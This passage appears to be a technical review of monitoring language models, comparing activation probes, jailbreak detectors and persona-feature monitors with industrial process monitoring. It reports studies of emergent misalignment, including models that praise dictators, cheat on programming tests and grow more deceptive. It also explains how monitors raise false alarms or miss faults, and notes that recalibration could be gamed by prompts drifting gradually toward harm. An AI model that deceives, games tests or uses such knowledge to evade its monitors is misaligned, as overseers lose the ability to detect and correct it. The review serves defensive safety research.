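The gain depended heavily on the choice of activations. The distance added only 0.5 to 1.2 points to the mean when the researchers took activations from the original Gemma model, before its training as a classifier. Neither set of activations came from the model that wrote the replies, so MOOD is indirect evidence about monitoring a deployed model's own activations. Loosening the classifier's limit is an alternative to adding the distance and takes less compute. With the limit set to allow 2% false alarms on familiar conversations, the classifier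 alone reached a mean of 44.1%.

### Twenty Swahili conversations

To measure false alarms on harmless novelty, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the limits as they were.

| Monitor | Mean detection | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a second model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
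| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, 20 Swahili conversations added to the reference set | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text, gave most of the improvement in detection with about a ninth of the false alarms. The Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly every Swahili conversation, although it had missed almost all the insecure code. If 5% of a company's harmless traffic were in Swahili, the method's overall false alarm rate would rise from 1% to 5.9%.

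Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set removed most of these alarms. Feng and colleagues do not explain why so few were enough, but the formula for the distance may explain it. The original reference conversations hardly vary in the direction that separates Swahili from English, so the formula divides a large shift by a tiny variance. A few examples far out in that direction raise the variance and so reduce the distance.

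Suppose the reference set holds *N* English conversations, and the typical Swahili conversation lies Δ standard deviations away in one shared direction. Adding *n* Swahili conversations multiplies the variance in that direction by about 1 + *n*Δ²/*N*. The shift's contribution to the squared distance becomes roughly

Δ² / (1 + nΔ²/N),

which can never exceed *N*/*n*, however foreign the new language is. With invented but plausible values of *N* = 40,000, *n* = 20 and Δ = 150, the contribution falls from 22,500 to about 1,840. A conversation that would score 60 in English then scores about 74 in Swahili, where before it scored about 162. Feng and colleagues give 50 to 100 as the typical range of distances, so the new score is unremarkable. One added conversation would have left it at about 134.

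This explanation assumes that the Swahili conversations shared a single large shift. They probably did, because they were translations of familiar conversations and differed only in language. A new group of real users would bring its own language, subjects, habits and tasks, and 20 examples might not cover them all. The result also comes from only one language and one base model, and 7.6% is still well above the intended 1%.

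The unchanged detection rate does not cover failures in Swahili, because the test included none. Once the formula discounts the direction of a language, harmful conversations in that language also score lower. The classifier alone raised no false alarms on Swahili, but it may also fail to recognise harm in Swahili. Testing both methods on unsafe Swahili conversations would show how well each detects harm in that language.

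### Harmless prompts that look malicious

Other harmless prompts are hard for detectors because they resemble attacks. For example, a shopkeeper who wants to stop shoplifters may ask how they work. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector designed partly to let such prompts through.

MTK keeps a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At every layer, it sorts the bank by distance from the new prompt and averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If three malicious prompts come first, followed by ten harmless ones, the average is 8.5. A harmless prompt's average should stay low at every layer, while a jailbreak's rises at some layers because the harmful request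 inside it still resembles the malicious prompts. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, learns the usual pattern across layers from harmless prompts and flags departures from it.

Ranking partly solves the problem of unfamiliar prompts, because a prompt can be far from everything in the bank and still score 5.5 if its nearest neighbours are harmless. However, MTK needs malicious examples, so it is no longer a pure anomaly score.

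Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of ordinary instructions, then tested the detectors on harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from a benchmark called OR-Bench. MTK flagged 2% of these prompts and caught 95% of the jailbreaks in the same test. Seven other detectors flagged between 3% and 55% of the OR-Bench prompts. When the researchers added OR-Bench prompts to those seven detectors' training data, they flagged between 1% and 27%, but six of them then caught fewer jailbreaks.

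However, a quarter of MTK's own harmless bank (200 prompts) also came from OR-Bench, which probably explains why it raised fewer false alarms on suspicious-looking prompts than on ordinary ones. MTK still did best in the fairer comparison with the retrained detectors, but the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a kind of alarming but harmless prompt that its bank lacks. The same reservation applies to the version for models that also process images, because its bank included 50 examples from the test's source. That version flagged 1.4% of suspicious-looking harmless inputs on one model and 7.3% on another, while its rivals flagged 11.5% to 44.5%.

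MTK's results on translated attacks have the reverse of the gap in MOOD's. MTK separated harmful requests in Zulu from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95. The harmless prompts were not translated into Zulu, so the test does not separate the effect of harm from the effect of language.

An outside test found much higher false alarm rates on real users' prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) ran the released MTK code with its original reference bank. It set the limit to give 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions, then applied the same limit to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot requests.

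| Model | Intended false alarm rate | Rate on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 11.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 27.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 25.2% |

Chance variation in 200 calibration prompts could explain a rate of up to about 8%, but these rates are higher. Curated instructions are evidently a poor sample of what people type. A linear probe trained on the same bank did little better on Llama-2-7B, at 19.8%, so training on labelled examples does not by itself prevent the problem.

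Using real users' prompts to set the limit improved control of false alarms, but it revealed that the detectors missed most attacks of certain types, including some types for which the AUROC was high. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that changing the reference bank to catch one type of attack could reduce detection of others. An engineer who adds harmless examples, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili, should therefore measure detection again for each type of fault.

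Monitors that read text have the same weakness. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four wordings of the prompt for a language model acting as judge. The wording with the highest detection rate caught 93% of injected instructions but also flagged 91.1% of harmless emails from one benchmark. The least sensitive wording caught 11% of injected instructions.

### A new steady state or a fault

Chemical plants have the same difficulty whenever they change a feed or a production rate. *Concurrent Canonical Variate Analysis for Process Operating Condition Deviations* (Sun, Jiang and Braatz, 2018) describes such changes as common and a source of high false alarm rates. Engineers have developed several ways to tell these changes from faults.

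Slow feature analysis uses the order of the readings. A plant that has moved to a new operating point sits in an unusual place but behaves normally there. A plant with a failing controller may stay near its usual place but move about in an unusual way. The method therefore charts position and movement separately. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) sets out the calculation:

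1. Estimate the covariance matrix Ψ of the centred readings *y* and decompose it as Ψ = AΠAᵀ.
2. Rescale each reading to z = Π^(−1/2)Aᵀy, so that the new variables are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
3. Subtract each *z* from the next one, and decompose the covariance matrix of these steps as PΩPᵀ.
4. Compute the features s = Pᵀz. The diagonal entry ωᵢ of Ω is the average squared step of feature *i*, so the features with the smallest ωᵢ are the slowest.

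The engineer keeps the slowest features and calculates one static and one dynamic statistic. If ṡᵢ is the latest step in feature *i*, they are

T² = Σ sᵢ²,

S² = Σ ṡᵢ²/ωᵢ.

A similar pair of statistics covers the fast features. In an invented example with one slow feature, ω is 0.04, so a typical step is 0.2. If the data are normally distributed, each statistic has a 99% limit of 6.6.

| State of the plant | T² | S² |
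|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, on average | 1 | 1 |
| The moment of a jump from 0 to 5 | 25 | 625 |
| Settled at about 5 | about 25 | about 1 |
| Swinging between −0.5 and 0.5 at every reading | 0.25 | 25 |

After the jump, T² stays above its limit but S² quickly returns to normal, which suggests a new steady state. The swinging feature stays within its usual range, so only S² detects it. The engineer takes a lasting T² alarm as a sign that conditions have changed, and uses only S² for the fault alarm.

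*Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) reports a case that follows this pattern. The static statistics raised alarms throughout the disturbance. The dynamic statistic raised an alarm at first and then returned to normal, and the affected variables settled near their set points after about 200 readings, or 10 hours. The paper classifies this as a normal change of operating condition. An ordinary PCA chart no longer showed a deviation after the 200th reading. In another case, both the static and dynamic statistics stayed above their limits, which the paper treats as a sign that maintenance is needed.

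The study nevertheless counted the disturbance in the first case as a fault. Calling its outcome normal makes sense because the control system had returned the plant to its targets. The dynamic statistic shows only that the plant had stopped changing unusually, so someone still has to decide whether the new state is acceptable. In *A Systematic Approach to Dynamic Monitoring of Industrial Processes*, Shang, Yang and Huang credit the method with effectively removing false alarms caused by normal changes in operating conditions, and extend it to second-order features.

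When a machine often switches among known states, engineers can also give each state its own model. *IIoT-Enabled Health Monitoring for Integrated Heat Pump System* (2021) does this for heat pumps by standardising the data from each operating pattern with that pattern's own mean and spread before extracting slow features. The equivalent for a language model would be a separate reference set for each language or type of task.

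For a language model, an engineer would first have to choose a sequence to monitor. Successive requests come from unrelated users, so the change in activations from one to the next means little. Two better candidates are the activations within one conversation and the hourly averages over all traffic. If a Swahili-speaking customer joined, the hourly average would jump and then settle, and the S² alarm would correctly stop. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that some features of activations persist over long stretches of text, which suggests that slow features also exist within a conversation.

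But a harmful change can settle too. If a faulty update suddenly made a model misbehave, the averages would jump once and stay there, and S² would indicate a new steady state. A jailbreak sent as a single request would provide no sequence in which to measure movement. Charting position and movement separately appears to be untested on language models, since none of the monitors described so far does it.

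### Alarms only when the product suffers

Another approach, quality-relevant monitoring, tests whether a change affects what the plant makes. It requires reference data for both process readings *x*, such as temperatures and flows, and quality measurements *y*, such as purity. It then separates process variation that predicts quality from variation that does not.

The traditional tool is partial least squares, which looks for combinations of process readings that vary most closely with quality. Pan, Dong and Qin's *Fault Diagnosis Using Concurrent Projection to Latent Structures* points out two defects in this method. The components it keeps still contain variation unrelated to quality, and the residual can vary too much for an SPE chart. The paper uses a refinement from Qin and Zheng's *Quality-Relevant and Process-Relevant Fault Monitoring with Concurrent Projection to Latent Structures*.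 The refined method first predicts quality from the process readings and keeps only the combinations that the prediction uses. It then applies PCA separately to the remaining process variation and to the unpredicted quality variation. This gives five statistics, each with its own limit.

| Statistic | What it covers in a plant | Possible counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| T² (joint) | Process variation that predicts quality | Activation changes that predict harmful replies |
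| T² (process) | Large process variation unrelated to quality | A new language or subject |
| SPE (process) | The remaining process variation | Patterns of activation absent from the reference set |
| T² (quality) | Large quality changes that the process readings fail to predict | Harmful replies that the activations did not predict |
| SPE (quality) | The remaining quality variation | Smaller unpredicted changes in the replies |

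Only the first and the last two concern the product. An operator could stop production when one of these three raises an alarm and log alarms from the others for review. *Representation Evaluation Block-based Teacher-Student Network for the Industrial Quality-relevant Performance Modeling* (2021) gives an example of each kind of fault. Every quality-relevant method it compared detected a fault involving dissolved oxygen. For another fault, the quality-relevant data looked basically the same as in normal operation, so the paper classes that fault as irrelevant to quality.

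The counterpart of product quality is a person's or second model's judgement of how harmful each reply is. If *y* is a single harm score, the joint T² is the predicted score in standard deviations, squared. This is effectively a linear probe, and researchers have tested many of those. The full method would add separate charts for the variation the probe ignores.

MOOD comes close to a test of this arrangement. Its classifier acts as the quality chart and did not flag harmless Swahili, while the Mahalanobis distance responds to any kind of change. Feng and colleagues add the two into one score, so a monitor can't treat their alarms differently. With separate limits, it could block replies that the classifier flags and send merely unfamiliar conversations to a reviewer. FrameShield raises alarms based only on a prompt's framing, which can be unusual even when the prompt is harmless. The five-chart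 method itself seems to have no published test on a language model.

Plant experience suggests two weaknesses to look for in such a test. According to Sun and colleagues, quality monitoring raises no alarm when a process behaves abnormally over time but the quality variables are unaffected. They therefore count a deviation in either the process's behavior over time or its quality variables as a fault, and chart both, with the Tennessee Eastman simulator as their example. Yin, Wang and Gao (2016) also report, in *Data-Driven Process Monitoring Based on Modified Orthogonal Projections to Latent Structures*, that some quality-related methods gradually stop working, depending on the size of the faults unrelated to quality. On a language model, a large harmless shift such as a change of language might distort the harm score in the same way.

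The quality measurements are another limitation. A laboratory can measure purity, though often slowly and at some cost. Judging harm is less certain, and the labels cover only the kinds of harm the judges look for. In MOOD, the classifier trained on such labels detected none of the insecure code.

### Limits that follow the process

The most direct way to handle changing conditions is to keep updating the reference. Recursive monitoring recalculates the mean, the covariance and the control limits as new readings arrive, giving less weight to old ones. For one sensor, the mean might be a running average like the EWMA chart's, with a small weight η on each new reading. After a harmless change, the mean moves towards the new level and the alarms stop.

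However, as Sun and colleagues note, the method cannot effectively distinguish a slowly drifting fault from a changed normal state. If a fault moves the readings by *r* at every step, the gap between a new reading and the updated mean levels off at *r*/η. With η = 0.01 and a drift of 0.005 standard deviations per reading, the gap settles at half a standard deviation. A 3-sigma chart then raises alarms on about 0.64% of readings, compared with 0.27% in normal operation. After 1,000 readings, the process is five standard deviations from where it began, and a chart with fixed limits would raise alarms on about 98% of readings.

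Slower updating makes a gradual fault easier to detect but prolongs the false alarms after a harmless change. Leaving readings that raised an alarm out of the updates does not help, because drifting readings seldom raise one.

For a language model, this would mean recalibrating on recent traffic, for example every night. If the system left out flagged conversations, it would exclude 98.4% of the Swahili ones, based on MOOD's result, and adapt very slowly. If it included them, it would also learn from any attacks it had flagged, and 20 similar conversations may be enough to make a pattern look normal. An attacker could use the recalibration to widen the limits by sending harmless-looking prompts that move gradually towards a harmful request.

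Feng and colleagues avoided this because they knew the 20 added conversations were harmless. They recommend that developers check unfamiliar conversations before adding them to the reference data. Their experiment and Tehabsim and colleagues' recalibration on real users' prompts come closest to testing this problem, but each changed the data only once, with examples already labelled as harmless. Neither tested a monitor that updated itself on unlabelled traffic while a fault grew slowly, which is the situation in which the method fails in a plant.

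## Before-and-after tests on updated and fine-tuned models

A monitor's alarm rate may change because of the traffic or the model. Running the same prompts through a model before and after an update can rule out the traffic. When Chen and colleagues switched monitors between two versions of the Tennessee Eastman simulator, every normal reading raised a false alarm. Language models add a difficulty because the update itself may be the fault that the monitor is meant to detect.

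### An old limit on a new model

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested what happens when a company replaces its model but keeps the old probe and control limit. They trained a linear probe to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and set its limit to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then froze both and switched to the updated model. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates, using two sets of prompts for two of the updates. For each test, they trained five probes and split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one set for setting the limit and another for measuring the false alarm rate.

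A limit counted as failed if the false alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. This happened in 11 of the 18 tests. The table shows eight of the 18 tests. An instruct model is one trained to follow instructions, and a base model has not had that training.

| Update | False alarm rate multiplied by | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
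| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | 2.4 | 42.0% → 54.1% | 0.916 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruct stage | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
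| Tulu-3-8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

The first five rows and the last three use different prompts, so their detection rates are not comparable. In the worst case, the first row, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor of 17.4 is an average over the 1,000 splits. A service with 10,000 harmless prompts a day would go from about 100 false alarms to about 1,500. The rate was higher still for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At one middle layer, the probe flagged 48% of them, up from 5%.

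In all ten tests where false alarms at least doubled, the detection rate also rose, as it would if someone had lowered the limit. The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect, with false alarms almost stopping and the probe detecting only half as many attacks. An operator might well have mistaken the drop in alarms for an improvement. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so it didn't indicate a shift in either direction.

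Eight of the 11 failures are less relevant to deployed chatbots than the other three, because they came from nine tests that started with a base model and fed it plain text, a setup few companies would monitor. The other nine tests covered later stages of training and new releases of instruct models, and the limit failed in three of them. In each of those three, either the prompt format or the settings for handling long texts had changed as well as the weights. After the four updates that changed only an instruct model's weights, the false alarm rate was between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value. Shire and Kim also cite an anonymous study, with a limit set for 5% false alarms, in which updates to an already trained chat model changed the rate less than updates to a base model did.

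Differences in hardware do not explain the failures. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of graphics processor and found identical activations at only one of 17 layers, largely as Khatri's work on rounding would suggest. But the false alarm rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. The problem is also not limited to linear probes, because a small neural network used instead of the probe failed in seven of the nine base-model tests. Raising the false alarm limit to 5% reduced failures from 11 to six.

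### Why false alarms move when AUROC does not

Shire and Kim explain most of the change with two numbers, the mean and the spread of the harmless prompts' scores. If these go from μ₀ and σ₀ to μ₁ and σ₁, their two-moment model moves each old score *x* to

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

and counts how many of the moved scores exceed the old limit.

Suppose the harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A limit of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the same limit is only (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2, or about 1.5, standard deviations above the mean, and it flags about 6.4% of harmless scores.

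| Change in the harmless scores | Share above 2.33 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Mean rises to 0.5 | 3.4% |
| Spread rises to 1.2 | 2.6% |
| Both | 6.4% |

Suppose harmful prompts had a mean score of 3 and a spread of 1 before the update, and the update changes their scores by the same formula. The detection rate rises from 75% to 93%, but AUROC stays at 0.983 because it depends only on the order of the scores, which the formula preserves.

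The model fits the real updates well. Shire and Kim registered their predictions for 63 combinations of update and layer before scoring them, and the modelled change in the false alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of cases. Most of the rates had barely changed, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was close in 77%, while a version that used only the shift in the mean was close in 41%. The model can explain a change only after the update, because it takes its mean and spread from the updated language model's own scores, so it can't be used for forecasting.

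Controlled fine-tuning gives some idea of what changes the scores. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and separately on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety examples. After 25 training steps, the false alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF.

The direction of the shift in activations accounts for the false alarms better than its size does. After 100 steps of safety training, the average harmless activation at layer 12 had moved 22 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of a single number in the activation. That is less than the 29 units it moved in 25 steps of general training, yet the worst false alarm rate after safety training was ten times its target. The shift from safety training had a cosine of about 0.035 with the probe's direction (0 means at right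 angles and 1 means parallel), while the shift from general training had a cosine of −0.001. Over 22 units, even this small cosine of 0.035 amounts to a shift of 0.8 units towards "harmful", compared with −0.04 for general training.

Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training pushing harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, though they ran each kind of training only once. If they are right, an update intended to make a model safer may cause the most false alarms.

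### Checking the old limit

An engineer who knows the model has changed can test whether the old limit still holds. Shire and Kim compared several tests on 156 combinations of update, prompt set and layer, about two-thirds of which had failed by their standard. The AUROC rule in the table raises an alarm if AUROC falls by 0.05 or more, or ends below 0.70. These criteria come from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026).

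| Check | Failed limits it flagged | Sound limits it passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of alarms on stored harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The estimated rate applies the reasoning of the worked example to harmless prompts that the engineer has kept. It treats their scores as normally distributed and computes

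R = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where *T* is the old limit and Q(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution above *z*. The check raises an alarm if R is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example, R is about 6.4. Simply counting how many stored prompts now exceed the limit works about as well and assumes nothing about the distribution. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% limit, however, the old count is only about ten, so chance alone can hide a doubling or create one.

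The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two whole distributions of scores and detects any difference too large to be chance. It found the most failures but also flagged nearly half of the limits that were still sound. Scores can move a good deal in the middle of the distribution without many crossing a limit near its edge. The test responds to any kind of change, which was also the weakness of the Mahalanobis distance on Swahili.

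Comparing the activations directly was no better at predicting false alarms. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a standard similarity measure that equals 1 for identical representations, but the false alarm rate tripled between them.

### Re-setting the limit

The repair is a short version of Phase I. The engineer runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model, scores them with the old probe, and sets the limit so that 1% of the scores exceed it. In the nine tests that started from base models, this brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair requires no new labels or retraining, but the engineer must have kept the prompts themselves and not just their scores.

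Re-setting the limit restores the false alarm rate, but the detection rate can still change. After the worst Mistral update, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new limit, down from 39.6% before the update. On the second set of prompts, it caught 62.6%, down from 71.3%. In the other tests, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic. The anonymous study that Shire and Kim cite found that prompts from a different population left the rate off target. Harmful prompts in the reference set also spoil the repair.

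Re-standardising the activations, the first step in a plant's Phase I, was riskier. Shire and Kim recalculated each number's mean and spread on the new model and kept the probe and limit unchanged. When they used the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, the false alarm rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. When they used simulated live traffic that was 99% harmless, it was 5 to 24 times its target, probably because a mostly harmless sample puts the new zero point among the harmless prompts and so makes every prompt look more harmful by comparison.

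### A study of ranking

Duan's own results are much less favourable to old probes, at least after fine-tuning. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four properties and re-tested them at six layers after 12 kinds of update. Some updates quantized the model. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

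| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The frequency of large drops in AUROC depended heavily on what the probe detected: 57% of tests for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests the model should refuse. Retraining a probe on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so in most cases the activations still contained the information but encoded it differently.

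To repair the old probes, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix that maps new activations back to old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, by Duan's criterion of recovering half the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried the same idea but measured the false alarm rate at the old limit. The rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 of 27 with another. An engineer who realigns a probe therefore still has to reset its limit.

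The two studies disagree about how often an update damages the ranking itself. Duan's AUROC criteria flagged nearly half of the fine-tuned cases in Duan's study but only two of 156 in Shire and Kim's. The studies used different models, prompts, tasks and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim could not separate the effects of these differences. The choice of tokens may explain part of the disagreement, since Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, whereas Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens. When Shire and Kim switched to the last position, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048, far more than in their main tests, although they had also reselected the layers.

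Duan's good result for quantization covers only the ranking, so it doesn't establish that a limit set before quantization still works afterwards. Shire and Kim cite another anonymous study, in which a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at the same limit after the model was pruned (some of its weights were deleted to save computation).

### When the update is the fault

Re-setting a limit treats the updated model as normal, which is safe only if the update is harmless. Some updates cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, when a model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes. MOOD's classifier had entirely missed insecure code in replies.

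*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Researchers can therefore compare the harmful change with an almost identical harmless one, which plant engineers can seldom do.

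Researchers usually measure misbehaviour by having a second language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In Nadaf's version, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models that have the same rate of misaligned answers on the eight questions and finds that they misbehave in different ways.

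### Measuring a shift along a named direction

A before-and-after monitor starts from the shift *d*, the average activation after training minus the average before, on the same prompts. Given a direction *v* that stands for some trait, it can report three numbers:

size = ‖d‖, movement along v = d·v/‖v‖, cosine = d·v/(‖d‖‖v‖).

An invented example with two-number activations shows how they differ. Let *v* be (1, 0).

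| Update | Shift | Size | Movement along v | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Harmless | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless but large | (3, 12) | 12.4 | 3 | 0.24 |

The first two updates can be told apart by direction but not by size. The third moves as far along *v* as the harmful one because it moves a long way overall, so a limit on movement along *v* alone would give a false alarm.

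Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind. To find *v*, a researcher has the original model answer questions as an evil character and as a harmless one, then takes the difference between the average activations. This doesn't require a misaligned model.

A direction can also appear to work better than it does. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models on insecure code and took the average difference between each model's activations before and after as *v*, which separated the two sets of activations with 99.6% accuracy. When Syed trained one of the models on secure code as a control, the accuracy was 50.0% and the effect size was exactly zero. The control training may not have taken effect, because harmless fine-tuning moved activations in all of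 the other studies here, and any consistent movement would have given better than chance accuracy. Also, the misbehaviour Syed measured was code in answers to non-coding questions, which is more a nuisance than a danger.

### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the relevant directions in OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of choosing them in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The directions are called features, and this list had 2.1 million. The search went as follows:

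1. Run 44 test questions through the model before and after harmful fine-tuning, and rank the features by how much their average activity rose.
2. Add each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations, and keep those that most strongly cause misbehaviour.
3. Subtract the survivors from the misaligned models' activations, and check that the misbehaviour decreases.
4. Read the texts that activate each survivor most strongly, and name it accordingly.

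The strongest of the ten remaining features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their comparison. This result is partly circular, because they had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. They also hadn't set a limit beforehand, so separating known models perfectly doesn't show how well a fixed limit would work.

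Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed training data come closer to a test of early warning. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They take this as a sign that the feature can reveal problems before ordinary tests do. An engineer who graded the monitor by the model's behaviour would count an alarm at 5% as false, because the model gave no misaligned answers to the test questions at that level.

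The alarm would have been useful in another experiment, in which GPT-4o was trained to cheat on programming tests. The model scored 0% for misalignment on the main test, but its toxic persona feature became more active, and other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Adding a single feature to an aligned model's activations caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned.

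Nadaf looked for the direction in Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning it. The model was given the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and Nadaf used the differences in activation to define a small set of persona directions. Blocking these directions during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones had no effect, so the persona directions help cause the misbehaviour. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and these results come from only one model.

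### Does size or direction predict misbehaviour?

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested the different measures in the same way and reported each one's errors. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA and saved a copy, called a checkpoint, every ten steps. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations at the last token. They also graded the model's answers and labelled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of them were misaligned.

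Nghiem and colleagues' own monitor uses seven directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence. It measures movement along each direction, and a regression model fitted on four training datasets turns the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%. The test used three other datasets, with 217 dangerous checkpoints and 251 safe ones. The rival measures were fitted and tested in the same way.

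| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Movement along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Profile of seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The size of the movement missed more dangerous checkpoints but flagged fewer safe ones, and it did slightly better overall as measured by AUROC. In Llama and Gemma, harmless training on school mathematics and harmful training on bad medical advice moved the seven traits in nearly the same direction, so only the size of the movement separated them. In Mistral and Qwen, both size and direction helped separate them.

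The size of the shift worked as well as it did partly because every run used the same recipe, with the same number of examples and steps. It is less reliable when the harmless and harmful training data are more alike. Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports, had GPT-4o write a sensible answer to each question, and trained each model on both versions. The sensible version moved Llama's profile 72% as far as the reckless one, and Qwen's 65% as far. Models trained on the sensible answers gave misaligned answers at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 7% to 26% for those trained on the reckless ones. The seven-trait monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

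The monitor's miss rate depends on the choice of traits. It missed 37% of dangerous checkpoints in the main test when it used seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, and 44% when it used seven random ones. The direction of movement therefore helps to separate harmful from harmless training, but the monitor needs several directions, the size of the movement along each, and labelled examples of both outcomes. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the harmful-advice and extreme-sports datasets from the calibration data, the miss rate rose to 68%. This dependence on labelled examples makes the monitor closer to a probe than to an anomaly score.

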